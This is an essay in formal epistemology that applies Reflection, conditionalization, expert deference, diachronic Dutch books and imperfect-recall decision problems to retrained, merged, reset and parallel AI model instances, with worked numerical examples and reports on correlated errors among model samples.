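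Meacham proposes that a believer with two predecessors should have a credence between those that conditionalization prescribes for each predecessor. If merging the parser notes brings no new evidence, the merged instance must stay between 0.75 and 0.8, which excludes the right answer, 12/13. Schwarz raises a similar worry about wasted information but sets such cases aside. Meacham's proposal does better if the merged instance counts the notes as new evidence. Updating the first instance's odds of 4 to 1 on the second's findings gives 12 to 1, as does updating the second's odds of 3 to 1 on the first's findings. Conditionalization then prescribes the same credence, 12/13, for both predecessors.

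If the notes record only credences, the merged instance also needs to know where the two instances started. As long as what each learned separately is independent, it can use the formula

merged odds = (first odds × second odds) / odds at the fork

In the parser example, the odds at the fork were 1, so dividing by them makes no difference. But suppose two copies of the coding agent fork at a credence of 0.632, or odds of 12 to 7, and each then sees another independent test fail. Each copy ends with odds of 48 to 7. The merged odds should be 192 to 7, a credence of about 0.965. Multiplying the copies' odds without dividing would give a credence of about 0.979, because it would count their shared starting point twice.

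Hedden mentions fusion, in which two people become one, as a possible problem for versions of conditionalization that rely on continuity. The resulting person would have to conform to two sets of earlier credences at once. But he doesn't base his argument on fusion, because it is unclear how anyone could combine two people, or which of their beliefs and desires the new person would have.

Combining the notes makes this less obscure. The merged instance can use all the evidence from both sets, and if all three instances run on the same weights, it doesn't have to choose between its predecessors' priors or dispositions. For the same reason, the case isn't a problem for conditionalization, since updating from either predecessor's credences gives 12/13.

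A conflict arises when the instances had different priors, perhaps because a developer retrained the model between running one and the other. Suppose one started from 0.3 and the other from 0.5, and the combined evidence again has a likelihood ratio of 12 to 1. Updating gives about 0.837 for the first and 0.923 for the second. If the merged instance is a continuation of both believers, conditionalization requires it to have both credences, which is impossible. Meacham's proposal would allow any credence in between, while Hedden would ask which prior was reasonable.

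Whether this is fusion depends on what the believer is. An editor who reads two reporters' notebooks doesn't become a continuation of both reporters, and she can judge their conclusions by her own prior. If the believer is the virtual instance, the merged instance is in the editor's position. If the believer is a character that survives in its notes, the merged instance may continue two earlier believers, and it then faces the conflict that Hedden left aside.

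## Should a system defer to its future states or to its parallel instances?

An instance that merges two sets of notes can read the evidence behind its predecessors' opinions, but often an instance has only the opinions. A developer might tell a model what its retrained successor will believe, or an agent might learn that nine other instances have reached the same conclusion it did. The system then has to decide how much weight to give an opinion without seeing the reasons for it.

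### Future opinions that deserve trust

Under Reflection, a believer should adopt her future credences now, and this is often good advice. Hedden imagines someone whose blood test results are in an envelope on her desk. She knows that, whatever the results are, she will be optimistic about her health once she has read them. She should be optimistic already, because her later opinion will rest on more evidence than she has now.

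But some future opinions don't deserve such trust. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) describes someone who is sure that after ten drinks she couldn't drive safely but would think she could. If she knows that she will have ten drinks tonight, Reflection requires her to be certain now that she will be able to drive safely afterward. Maher points out that the drinking may not be voluntary, so the case can't be dismissed by saying that a rational person wouldn't drink so much.

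A defender of Reflection could say that the drunk person is someone else, so the principle doesn't apply. Maher calls this a desperate move, since nobody really thinks that ten drinks destroy a person's identity. The move is less desperate for a model, because if the believer is the virtual instance, a retrained successor is a different believer. Reflection then doesn't apply to the successor's credences, and the model still has to decide how much weight to give them.

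An agent that expects to forget, such as one that knows a reset is coming, is another exception. Someone eating cereal may know that in ten years she will be unsure what she had for breakfast today, but that gives her no reason to be unsure now.

Hedden considers a simple repair, which is to obey Reflection unless one expects to be irrational or to have lost evidence. This handles the drinker and the breakfast, but it doesn't excuse someone merely because she dislikes what she expects to believe. Briggs discusses a small-town scientist who thinks he has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists like him come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that he should lower his credence now, before the contrary evidence arrives, if he expects that evidence to be true and not misleading. Similarly, a coding agent should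 already doubt that it has fixed a bug if it knows that most of the bugs it calls fixed turn up again in later tests.

### Distorted Reflection

A believer is rarely certain either that her future opinion will be sound or that it won't. For the cases in between, Briggs proposes a rule called Distorted Reflection:

P0(H | P1(H) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which the believer expects r to overstate what her future evidence will support. To calculate it, she lists the ways W in which she might end up with a credence of r. For each one, she takes the gap between r and her present credence in H given W, then averages the gaps:

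D = sum over all W of [r − P0(H | W)] × P0(W | P1(H) = r)

Briggs applies the rule to a magician, Persi, who can convince anyone that he knows how a fair coin landed. A listener is 90% confident that he knows and 10% confident that he is guessing. If he says heads, she will become certain of heads. But her present credence in heads, given that he says so, is only 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. She should therefore discount her future certainty by D = 0.05.

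Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in H, and a developer tells it that its retrained successor will have a credence of 0.9. The model assigns a 60% probability to the change reflecting new evidence, which the successor will weigh correctly. Otherwise, the change will be no evidence for or against H.

| How the successor reaches 0.9 | Probability | Credence in H now, given this | Gap from 0.9 |
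|---|---|---|---|
| Training on new evidence | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Training that carries no information about H | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

D is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so the model's credence should now be 0.9 − 0.16, or 0.74.

The 60% has to be the model's estimate after it hears the figure of 0.9, because that figure may depend on how the successor was trained. Suppose that before hearing it, the model gave a 60% chance to training on evidence, which was equally likely to move the successor to 0.9 or to 0.1. The alternative was training by raters who like confident answers, which was sure to produce 0.9. Hearing 0.9 then lowers the chance that the training involved evidence to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43, and the model's credence in H should be only about 0.67.

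Briggs shows that Distorted Reflection follows from the probability axioms alone, so it doesn't determine how far a model should trust its successor. Like Bayes' theorem, it breaks a hard question into easier ones, but the model still needs its own estimate of how the training will work.

In one of Briggs's cases, an agnostic is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where the professors all hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects to leave with a high credence in God's existence. She should ignore that future credence if she thinks the program will ruin her judgment, but adopt it in advance if she thinks the program will make her sensitive to evidence she now misses. If she expects some of each, she should move part of the way toward it. A model whose successor will reason by different standards has the same three options.

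### Deferring to an expert

Even with the exception for irrationality and lost evidence, Reflection covers only deference to future states, although an earlier state can be the better guide. If the person in the breakfast example later finds a diary entry in which she wrote that she was sure she had cereal, she should believe that she did. Under a more general principle, a believer should defer to whichever of any two of her states she considers better placed to judge, whether it is the earlier or the later one.

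This principle gives no clear answer when a believer loses some evidence and then gains some. An agent that forgets a test result in a reset and then reads a new error log is better informed than its predecessor in one way and worse informed in another. Ideally, it would have the credence that its predecessor would have reached by reading the log, but neither the agent nor its predecessor has that credence.

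Hedden goes further and removes the reference to oneself. He defines an expert as someone the believer takes to have strictly more evidence than she has and to evaluate it rationally. His rule, Expert Deference, is

P(H | A is an expert with credence n in H) = n

where P is the believer's credence and A can be her later self, her earlier self or a weather forecaster. The drunk driver isn't an expert because she isn't rational, and the person who has forgotten her breakfast isn't one because she has lost evidence.

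A retrained successor often fails this test even if its training was sound. Suppose the training data contained good evidence for H, but the present instance's context contains evidence against H that the successor will never see. Each then has evidence the other lacks, so the instance shouldn't simply adopt the successor's credence. If the successor moved from 0.5 to 0.9 on independent evidence, its odds for H are 9 to 1. If the instance's private evidence is three times as likely when H is false as when H is true, the combined odds are 3 to 1, and the instance's credence should be 0.75.

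Experts might also disagree. If Alice gives rain a credence of 0.5 and Bob gives it 0.75, a believer can't match both. Hedden replies that she can't rationally be certain that two experts disagree in this way. Experts know everything she knows, so if she knows both of their credences, each of them knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who share a prior, and whose credences are common knowledge between them, must have the same credence.

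Hedden's experts share a prior because he accepts Uniqueness, the view that only one prior is rational. Without Uniqueness, two models from different companies could both have more information than the agent consulting them and still give different answers. The agent would have to decide which model's prior to trust.

### Choosing a change of mind

Maher uses Reflection to say what counts as learning, but he doesn't think rationality requires a believer to satisfy it. On his account, a believer regards a possible change in her credences as learning just when she satisfies Reflection with respect to it. The change doesn't have to come from new observations. Someone who doesn't know the square root of 289 can expect to find it by thinking, and can trust now whatever answer she will reach. A model could regard a longer stretch of reasoning as learning in the same way.

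According to Maher, it is often irrational to choose a change in belief that one doesn't regard as learning. Suppose a bookie offers a bet on a fair coin that pays $1 for a correct call and loses $2 for a wrong one. A free drug will make the bettor certain of either heads or tails, at random. After taking it, she would accept the bet, sure of winning. But she now believes she would have only an even chance, which makes the bet worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2, an expected loss of $0.50, so she should not take the drug.

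Maher proves a general result of this kind. Suppose two options matter only through their effect on later decisions, and the first would teach the believer nothing that the second wouldn't. If only the second is sure to satisfy Reflection, she can't expect to do better by choosing the first. The result doesn't cover cases where someone is rewarded for the belief itself, or where a flawed change in belief is the only way to get useful information. For example, if Persi is right 90% of the time, listening to him and then betting gains $0.70 on average, even though the listener will become more certain than she should.

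Retraining can be worthwhile for the same reason. If the successor with a credence of 0.9 took the bookie's bet on H, the present model would value the bet at 0.74 × $1 − 0.26 × $2, or $0.22. Without information about the training, the model would keep its credence of 0.5 and decline the bet.

But models don't usually choose their retraining. Maher's result is about which acts to choose, so it doesn't apply to a model that merely learns that a developer will retrain it. The model can still decide what to believe in the meantime. The developer does have a choice, and she should judge whether the change counts as learning by her own credences, which may differ from the model's. She may know that 0.9 is close to the truth and that the model's 0.5 came from poor data. She may then see the change as a correction even if it looks like a drug to the model. The result takes the chooser's present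 credences for granted, so it can't show that a model would be right to oppose a change meant to improve them.

An agent has some choice over its later credences when it writes notes or when developers train a model on questions and answers the agent has written. If it is 90% sure that a bug is gone, it shouldn't write "the bug is certainly gone", because a successor that believed the note would be more confident than the agent thinks is justified.

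### Ten instances that agree

Expert Deference doesn't determine how parallel instances should respond to each other's opinions, because none of them necessarily has strictly more evidence than the rest. An instance can still treat agreement among them as evidence.

Suppose ten judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all ten say yes, someone who started with even odds should now give odds of (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, that the answer is yes. If the ten are instead copies that are each right 70% of the time but must all answer alike, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the first answer, and the odds should rise only to 7 to 3.

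Agreement among the judges loses most of its value as evidence if there is even a small chance that they are all repeating a single answer. The table gives the odds after ten unanimous answers, assuming the judges sometimes do this and otherwise judge independently.

| Chance that all ten repeat one answer | Odds that they are right | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,800 to 1 | 0.9998 |
| 1% | 12 to 1 | 0.92 |
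| 10% | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.70 |

Ten independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would all be right only about 3% of the time, so unanimity is a sign that something other than the truth may have led them to the same answer. Instances can share many causes of error. A false claim in the training data affects every instance that runs on the resulting weights, and a misleading question, a planted message or a faulty tool can affect every instance that meets it. Using different prompts removes some of these causes, but the instances still share their weights.

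### Correlated errors in practice

Copies can give different answers because of random sampling, but their errors can still be highly correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) treats the answers to any one question as independent draws from the model's distribution for that question. The correlation arises because the model is likely to be right on some questions and likely to be wrong on others.

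For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on easy yes-or-no questions, which make up three quarters of the total, and 10% of the time on hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If ten samples agree, the odds are 3 to 1 that they are right, because the question may be a hard one on which they are all wrong. A hundred unanimous samples would give the same odds, because unanimity is equally likely on easy and hard questions.

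Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models in teams of up to 30 samples. On questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, the correlation between samples in whether they were right ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. (In the example just given, it is about 0.57.) They convert a correlation ρ into an effective team size with the formula

effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

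At a correlation of 0.78, 30 samples are equivalent to about 1.27 independent ones, and adding more samples cannot raise that figure above about 1.28. Going from two samples to 30 raised the accuracy of a vote by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test.

The pattern was similar for rough numerical estimates. About 87% of the squared error came from a bias that all of a model's samples shared on a given question, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. Making one model's answers more random lowered the correlation but didn't improve its votes, because the extra variety consisted of more wrong answers.

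These figures may overstate the problem for leading systems. The models had at most 20 billion parameters, and the prompts asked for an answer before any reasoning. Two of the models reasoned first anyway. Their correlation averaged 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others, and voting among 30 samples raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Models that reason at length may gain more from repeated sampling, though their samples are still far from independent.

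In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models stood in for individual voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not improve representation of the worst-served group of voters.

Disagreement among copies with identical contexts is a useful sign that the model has no settled answer. Agreement mainly shows that an answer isn't an accident of sampling, and the model can still be consistently wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguishes agreement that comes from a stable preference for one wrong answer from any further dependence between samples. Instances that read each other's notes could have both problems.

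The risk of taking unanimity as a sign of truth is greatest on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three benchmarks, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a fourth, with expert-level questions, 79% were wrong.

New evidence exposes shared errors better than more votes do. When the researchers asked again with retrieved counter-evidence added to the context, between 14% and 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without new evidence changed none of the 746 answers tested. Still, surviving the counter-evidence is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. If 20% of unanimous answers are wrong, and the counter-evidence changes 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones, about 17% of the unchanged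 answers are wrong.

Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families was about as informative as two independent judges. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that five models from different developers together made better numerical estimates than any one of them alone. But when such teams voted on questions with definite answers, they did worse than their strongest member.

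Ten copies that reread the same failed test add no evidence of a bug beyond the test result, however firmly they agree. An instance should therefore check what evidence its parallel instances used before deciding how much weight to give their agreement.

### When successive states distrust each other

Deference depends on trust, and a system without it can get stuck making poor choices. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, an online research post, treats an agent as a series of momentary decision-makers that share a single reward. In one example, a man called Dean wants to work hard but stays up late because he doesn't believe his future selves would make good use of an early night. In the post's mathematical version, every state is right about what its successors will do and none can do better by changing its own choice, yet the series as a whole does badly.

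An agent that works through a series of resets could fall into this pattern. Suppose each instance writes either careful or hasty notes, and its successor either trusts the notes or repeats the checks. Careful notes take one minute, and repeating the checks takes three. Trusting hasty notes leads to mistakes that waste five minutes. The successor can't tell which kind of notes it has, and both instances try to minimize the total time lost.

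| | Successor trusts the notes | Successor repeats the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful notes | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Hasty notes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |

If every successor repeats the checks, the minute spent on careful notes is wasted, so each instance writes hasty ones. Successors are then right to repeat the checks. The agent loses three minutes at every reset instead of one, even though all its instances share a goal and have accurate beliefs about each other. A better rule for deference wouldn't help, because successors are already right to give hasty notes little weight.

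*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* suggests that a shared identity could solve the problem. A recovering alcoholic may stay sober because sobriety has become part of who she is, not because she has calculated how a drink would affect her later choices. Similarly, states that see themselves as one agent might keep to a common standard and expect each other to do the same. The post presents this as a conjecture and acknowledges that ideas drawn from human examples may not apply to AI.

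Hao and Ho's experiment suggests that developers could train a model to identify with its successors, but that wouldn't make the model write its notes carefully. If successors began to trust the notes while their predecessors still wrote hastily, the time lost would rise from three minutes to five, so the two habits have to change together. This is easier to arrange for a model than for Dean, because the same weights determine how it writes and reads notes, and a developer can also put a standing instruction in every context. Notes from before the change would still be hasty, so successors should keep checking those.

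## Does a guaranteed loss across successive states show irrationality?

Instances that leave each other hasty notes waste time, even though each responds sensibly to what it expects the others to do. Some philosophers think that a believer who breaks the updating norms risks something worse, because it can accept bets at different times that are each acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss. Such a set of bets is called a diachronic Dutch book. It exploits a change in credence over time, unlike Goldstein's bets, which exploited a model's answers to separate questions.

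### Bets before and after retraining

Hedden gives an example with three bets. To apply it to an AI system, suppose a coding agent can bet its owner's money. E is the claim that a test will fail, and H is the claim that the program has a bug. The agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.75 in H given E. Developers are about to retrain it, and afterwards a failed test will leave it with a credence of only 0.65 in H.

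Before the retraining, a bookie pays the agent 1 cent to accept two bets. In the first, the agent pays $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if there is a bug, with a refund if the test passes. In the second, it wins $5 if the test fails and loses $5 if the test passes. Both bets are fair by the agent's credences, so the extra cent makes them worth taking. If the test then fails, the bookie pays the retrained agent another cent to sell the same kind of ticket for $65, a fair price at a credence of 0.65 in a bug.

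| Outcome | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes | $0 | −$5 | not offered | −$5 |
| Test fails, bug | $25 | $5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| Test fails, no bug | −$75 | $5 | $65 | −$5 |

The owner loses $5 whatever happens, less a cent or two. If the test fails, the agent has bought a ticket for $75 and sold it for $65, which loses $10. The second bet spreads that loss evenly over both test results. Briggs gives a general form of the argument, in which the guaranteed loss is

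stake × P0(E) × (difference between the planned and the actual later credence)

The guaranteed loss here is $100 × 0.5 × 0.10, or $5. If the later credence were higher than planned, the bookie would take the other side of each bet.

The bookie has to know in advance which way the agent's credence will move to guarantee a loss. Suppose the developers were going to train the agent on bug reports that were equally likely to move its credence to 0.65 or to 0.85. The bookie wouldn't know whether to start by selling a ticket or buying one. A predictable shift therefore exposes the agent to a sure loss in a way that learning from evidence doesn't.

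As Hedden explains, David Lewis used this argument to defend conditionalization, and van Fraassen used it to defend Reflection. They concluded that violating these norms is irrational because it sometimes leads an agent to make a series of choices that is predictably bad for her. In the version for Reflection, E is the claim that the agent's later credence in H will be 0.65, and the same three bets produce the same loss.

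### A prisoner's dilemma between states

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Hedden argues that the bets put a believer's earlier and later states in the same position. The table shows what the bets are worth in dollars, including the cents the bookie pays. The first figure in each cell uses the agent's credences before retraining, and the second uses the retrained agent's credences after a failed test.

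| | Retrained agent accepts bet 3 | Retrained agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent accepts bets 1 and 2 | −4.985 / −4.98 | 0.01 / −4.99 |
| Earlier agent refuses | −4.995 / 0.01 | 0 / 0 |

By its own credences, each state does slightly better by accepting the bets it is offered, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither accepted. Hedden points out that we don't usually call the prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma irrational, either individually or as a pair. Treating successive states of one believer differently from the prisoners assumes that rationality requires those states to agree, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

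Maher and the philosopher Isaac Levi have objected that a believer would foresee the trap and refuse the first bets. This objection works if the bookie offers the third bet only to an agent that has accepted the first two. If he will offer it anyway, refusing the first two just makes the agent a cent worse off, as the left-hand column shows. The earlier agent's problem is what it expects its successor to do, and it would pay almost $5 to prevent that.

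### When one owner bears the loss

Prisoners in the usual dilemma each care about their own sentence. If both cared only about the total years served, they would keep quiet and the dilemma would disappear. The coding agent and its successor are already both trying to make money for the same owner, but their dilemma remains because they disagree about how likely a bug is.

Hedden makes a similar point about people. A person normally cares about her future self, so when her earlier and later states together incur a guaranteed loss, it is because they disagree about how to serve their shared interests. He thinks concern for one's future self should be reflected in one's preferences and doesn't require a separate rule against being exploitable over time.

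A guaranteed loss to one owner can also arise when nobody's beliefs are at fault. In the earlier example of the office assistant, Ana's instance has a credence of 0.9 that the budget meeting is on Monday, and Ben's has a credence of 0.1. A stranger could pay Ben's instance $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the meeting is on Monday, and sell the same kind of ticket to Ana's instance for $90. If both instances bet with the company's money, the company loses $80 whichever day the meeting is on. Yet each instance has the credence that its evidence supports, and the loss arises even if both bets are made at the same time.

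The company does have a reason to change something, perhaps by letting the instances share what they know or by allowing only one of them to bet. Neither remedy implies that Ana's instance should have had a different credence given what it knew. Similarly, the loss to the retrained agent's owner shows that the agent's credences before and after retraining conflict, but not which of them is wrong. The owner would avoid the loss if the credence after a failed test were 0.75 both times, 0.65 both times, or even 0.2 both times.

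Hedden also doubts that a financial loss is the right kind of reason. Being open to exploitation is a practical reason to conditionalize, but the norm is supposed to tell us what to believe. He considers restating the argument without money, as a conflict between three requirements: the earlier agent ought to accept the first two bets, the later one ought to accept the third, and nobody ought to accept all three. He rejects the last requirement because no single state can carry out the whole series. This answer defends the two states of the coding agent against the charge of irrationality. But a developer who decides both when the agent may bet and when to retrain it does control the whole series, so we can criticize her for arranging a sure loss.

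### Incoherence and self-doubt

The betting argument may also prove too much, because it supports Reflection as strongly as conditionalization, and Reflection gives bad advice to anyone who expects to be drunk or to forget. The philosopher David Christensen therefore distrusts the betting arguments for both. He thinks a conflict between one's beliefs at different times is no worse than a disagreement between two people. Briggs disagrees, arguing that people could not plan or reason if their earlier and later selves agreed no more than strangers do.

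Briggs tries to save the argument for conditionalization by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because her beliefs can't all be true. Someone who only suspects that she has contradictory beliefs is self-doubting. She must be wrong about something, but her suspicion could be true, and she may have good evidence for it.

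To tell the two apart, Briggs holds the bets fixed and asks whether they would lose in every possible situation, including those where the agent has different beliefs. The bets against an agent that violates conditionalization lose $5 whether or not the test fails and whether or not there is a bug, so they show incoherence by this standard.

The bets against an agent that violates Reflection don't show that it is irrational. The first two bets depend on whether the agent's later credence will be 0.65. If it turns out to be something else, the bookie never offers the third bet and the agent loses $5 on the second. But if its credence had become 0.65 and there had been a bug, the first two bets would have won $30. The loss therefore depends on a fact about the agent's own beliefs. According to Briggs, an agent that violates Reflection merely suspects that it will fail to conditionalize, and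 this suspicion can be entirely reasonable if the failure is unavoidable.

The contrast depends on what we hold fixed. Briggs assumes that the agent can't be mistaken about its evidence, and so considers only situations with the same test result. If we kept all three bets but let the result vary, the agent would win $60 in a situation where the test passed and there was no bug. Hedden cites Anna Mahtani's 2012 rebuttal of Briggs.

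If the distinction holds, a model does nothing wrong by expecting that retraining will distort its credences. Briggs would say there is incoherence once the retrained model actually moves to 0.65. But this is a criticism of a believer only if the models before and after retraining are the same believer, and the bets don't show whether they are.

### Planning to conditionalize

Briggs says that coherence over time should rule out belief-revision policies that make no sense from the believer's current perspective. This suggests applying the norm to the policy instead of to each later state. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what a system will do or believe in each situation, with the same response in situations it can't tell apart.

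The best-known argument of this kind is in Greaves and Wallace's *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006). It shows that a believer who must choose an updating rule before the evidence arrives will expect conditionalization to make her credences most accurate.

For example, the coding agent might choose before the test what credence x to have in a bug if the test fails. It now gives a bug a credence of 0.75 in that case, so its expected squared error is

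0.75(1 − x)² + 0.25x² = 0.1875 + (x − 0.75)²

The expected error is lowest when x is 0.75, the credence that conditionalization requires. Planning for a credence of 0.65 would raise it from 0.1875 to 0.1975. The same reasoning applies if the test passes. The expected error of the whole plan is the average over the two results, weighted by their probabilities, so a plan that is best for each result is also best overall.

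*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out a proof with this structure for an older argument by Brown, which compares updating rules by their expected utility. For example, if the coding agent chose all its responses in advance, it would plan to refuse the third bet, because by its present credences that bet loses $10 on average if the test fails. A plan chosen using one set of credences never guarantees a loss, since refusing every bet would be better.

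The argument assumes, among other things, that the later state will carry out the plan and will receive something it can conditionalize on. Schoenfield (2017), who examines Greaves and Wallace's argument, notes that the usual talk of learning presupposes that we can characterize any body of information as a proposition. A failed test fits this description fairly well, but a reward or a direct edit to the weights may not correspond to any proposition the model learned.

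The argument also judges the later credence by the earlier ones. It requires a strictly proper measure of accuracy, such as squared error, under which any agent whose credences obey the probability axioms expects those credences to be the most accurate. But this applies to the retrained agent too. With a credence of 0.65, it expects a squared error of 0.2275, and it expects that returning to 0.75 would raise this to 0.2375. So the original agent has a good reason to plan to conditionalize, but its successor may have no reason to follow the plan.

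A related argument by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew applies after the evidence arrives. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) restates it with three premises: accuracy is the only fundamental value for credences, accuracy measures are strictly proper, and a believer should maximize "evidentially-truncated" expected utility. She evaluates her options with her earlier credences, counting only the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. On these premises, the later state should conditionalize, but a defender of the time-slice view would ask why it should use the earlier credences at all.

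The policy argument also applies to resets. A policy can't assign different credences to situations the agent can't tell apart. So if a reset will erase all trace of a test, the most accurate plan is to return to the starting credence after the reset. Titelbaum's rule for forgetting gives the same answer.

### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also make a good plan look bad to the person carrying it out. In a problem introduced by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in 1997, a driver on a highway with two exits that look alike can't remember, when he reaches one, whether he has already passed the other. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for taking neither. No bookie is involved, and as *absent minded driver dilemma* observes, the driver himself creates any problem he has.

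A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. To get 4, he has to do different things at two exits he can't tell apart, so he has to leave it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* works out that this is highest when p is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

Now suppose the driver is following this plan and comes to an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so his credence that this is the first exit should arguably be

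1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5

He decides to reconsider the whole plan and asks which probability q of continuing would be best from here on. If he is at the first exit, he expects 4q − 3q², as before. If he is at the second, he expects 4(1 − q) + q. His overall expectation is

(3/5)(4q − 3q²) + (2/5)(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

which is highest when q is 1/3. He now wants to exit twice as often as he planned, although all he has learned is that he has reached an exit, which he knew would happen. If he followed the new plan on every trip, he would earn only 1 on average.

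The new plan isn't stable either. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 should have a credence of 3/4 that he is at the first exit, and on reconsidering he would switch to continuing with probability 1/2. The only plan he would have no reason to change is continuing with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency between planning and acting. At an exit, the driver can choose only what to do now. He should take it as given that at the other exit he continues with probability 2/3. If he exits now, he expects

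(3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 1.6

If he continues, he expects 1 if this is the second exit. If it is the first, he has a 1/3 chance of getting 4 at the next exit and a 2/3 chance of getting 1, which comes to 2. Continuing is therefore worth

(3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

The driver mistakenly counted the same influence twice. His credence of 3/5 comes from treating each arrival at an exit as a separate occasion for choice, but he then assumed that his choice on one occasion would change what he does on both. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes two consistent ways to reason. The driver can count arrivals and assume that his choice changes only his present act, as Aumann, Hart and Perry do, or he can count whole trips and assume that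 any change applies at both exits. Every trip passes the first exit, so the second method gives the original formula and the answer 2/3.

### AI systems that forget by design

An agent that gets the same request twice, with a reset in between, is in the absentminded driver's position. Tewolde and colleagues give several reasons why developers might build such systems. A driving assistant that takes over when a human makes a serious error has to judge how well that person generally drives, but privacy rules may forbid it to store information about earlier errors. A system spread over many machines may have to act on one without access to what it learned on another. Users may also run the same program in many separate contexts, and it can be useful to treat these instances as one agent.

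*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People might tell it about their health only if it deletes its data on anyone it finds unsuitable. The paper also discusses safety tests in simulated environments, which work best if the system can't distinguish a test from real use, so it must also forget whether it has been tested before.

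Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, distinguish two kinds of memory loss. A forgetful agent can't remember what it observed or chose. An absent-minded agent can't remember whether it has made a choice, so it has to use the same rule each time. The difference affects how an agent should use randomness.

Fox and colleagues describe a forgetful player, Bob, who tries to outguess Alice at heads or tails. He submits a move in advance and has to confirm it on the day, and he loses if the two differ. Alice can exploit him if he always plays heads, but if he picks at random each time, his two moves will differ half the time. He should instead toss a coin once, before the game, to fix a rule for both occasions. A developer could arrange this for two instances by putting the same random number in both contexts. The absent-minded driver,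 however, needs to randomize separately at each exit, because a single coin toss at the start would make him take the first exit or none. A model that always gave its most probable answer would also do the same thing at both exits, so it would earn at most 1.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. In the 2026 experiments, a commercial program designed to find the best policy failed on all but tiny problems. The researchers therefore looked for policies that no change to a single act would improve. Regret matching, a family of methods that favor actions that would have done better so far, consistently found such policies faster than standard methods on 61 test problems, often by orders of magnitude.

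The best policy always passes this weaker test, but bad policies can pass it too. In one of the 2023 examples, a player can earn 5 only by choosing "left" and then "right" at two moments she can't tell apart. If she always chooses a third option, "center", she gets nothing, and changing her choice at just one of those moments wouldn't help. Choosing between "left" and "right" at random would earn 1.25 on average. Similarly, instances that keep writing hasty notes would do better under a different policy, but no single instance can improve the result by changing only its own choice.

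### Commitments among copies

A plan helps only if later states follow it. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes a consistency principle for agents that expect to be copied or to lose their memories. Under this principle, an agent can commit its future copies to a decision, unless a copy doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences. A person might commit by putting money in escrow or making a public promise. An agent with access to its own decision procedure could rewrite it, and a developer can give every instance of a model the same standing instruction.

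Both exceptions matter for AI systems. An agent that makes a resolution but never writes it down can't bind the instance that starts after a reset. Retraining may change a model's preferences, so its successor may have a record of the commitment but no preference for keeping it. Even exact copies can have different preferences in the relevant sense. If each copy's preference is "everything for me", the wording is the same, but the preferences conflict over who should get the money.

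Armstrong uses the principle to decide what copies should do without first deciding what they should believe. Take the earlier case in which a developer starts one instance if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Each instance can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 on tails. If the instances share a goal and care about the total amount earned, the expected gain from a plan to buy is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x

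so they should buy at any price below about 67p. If they care about the average gain per instance, it is

½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x

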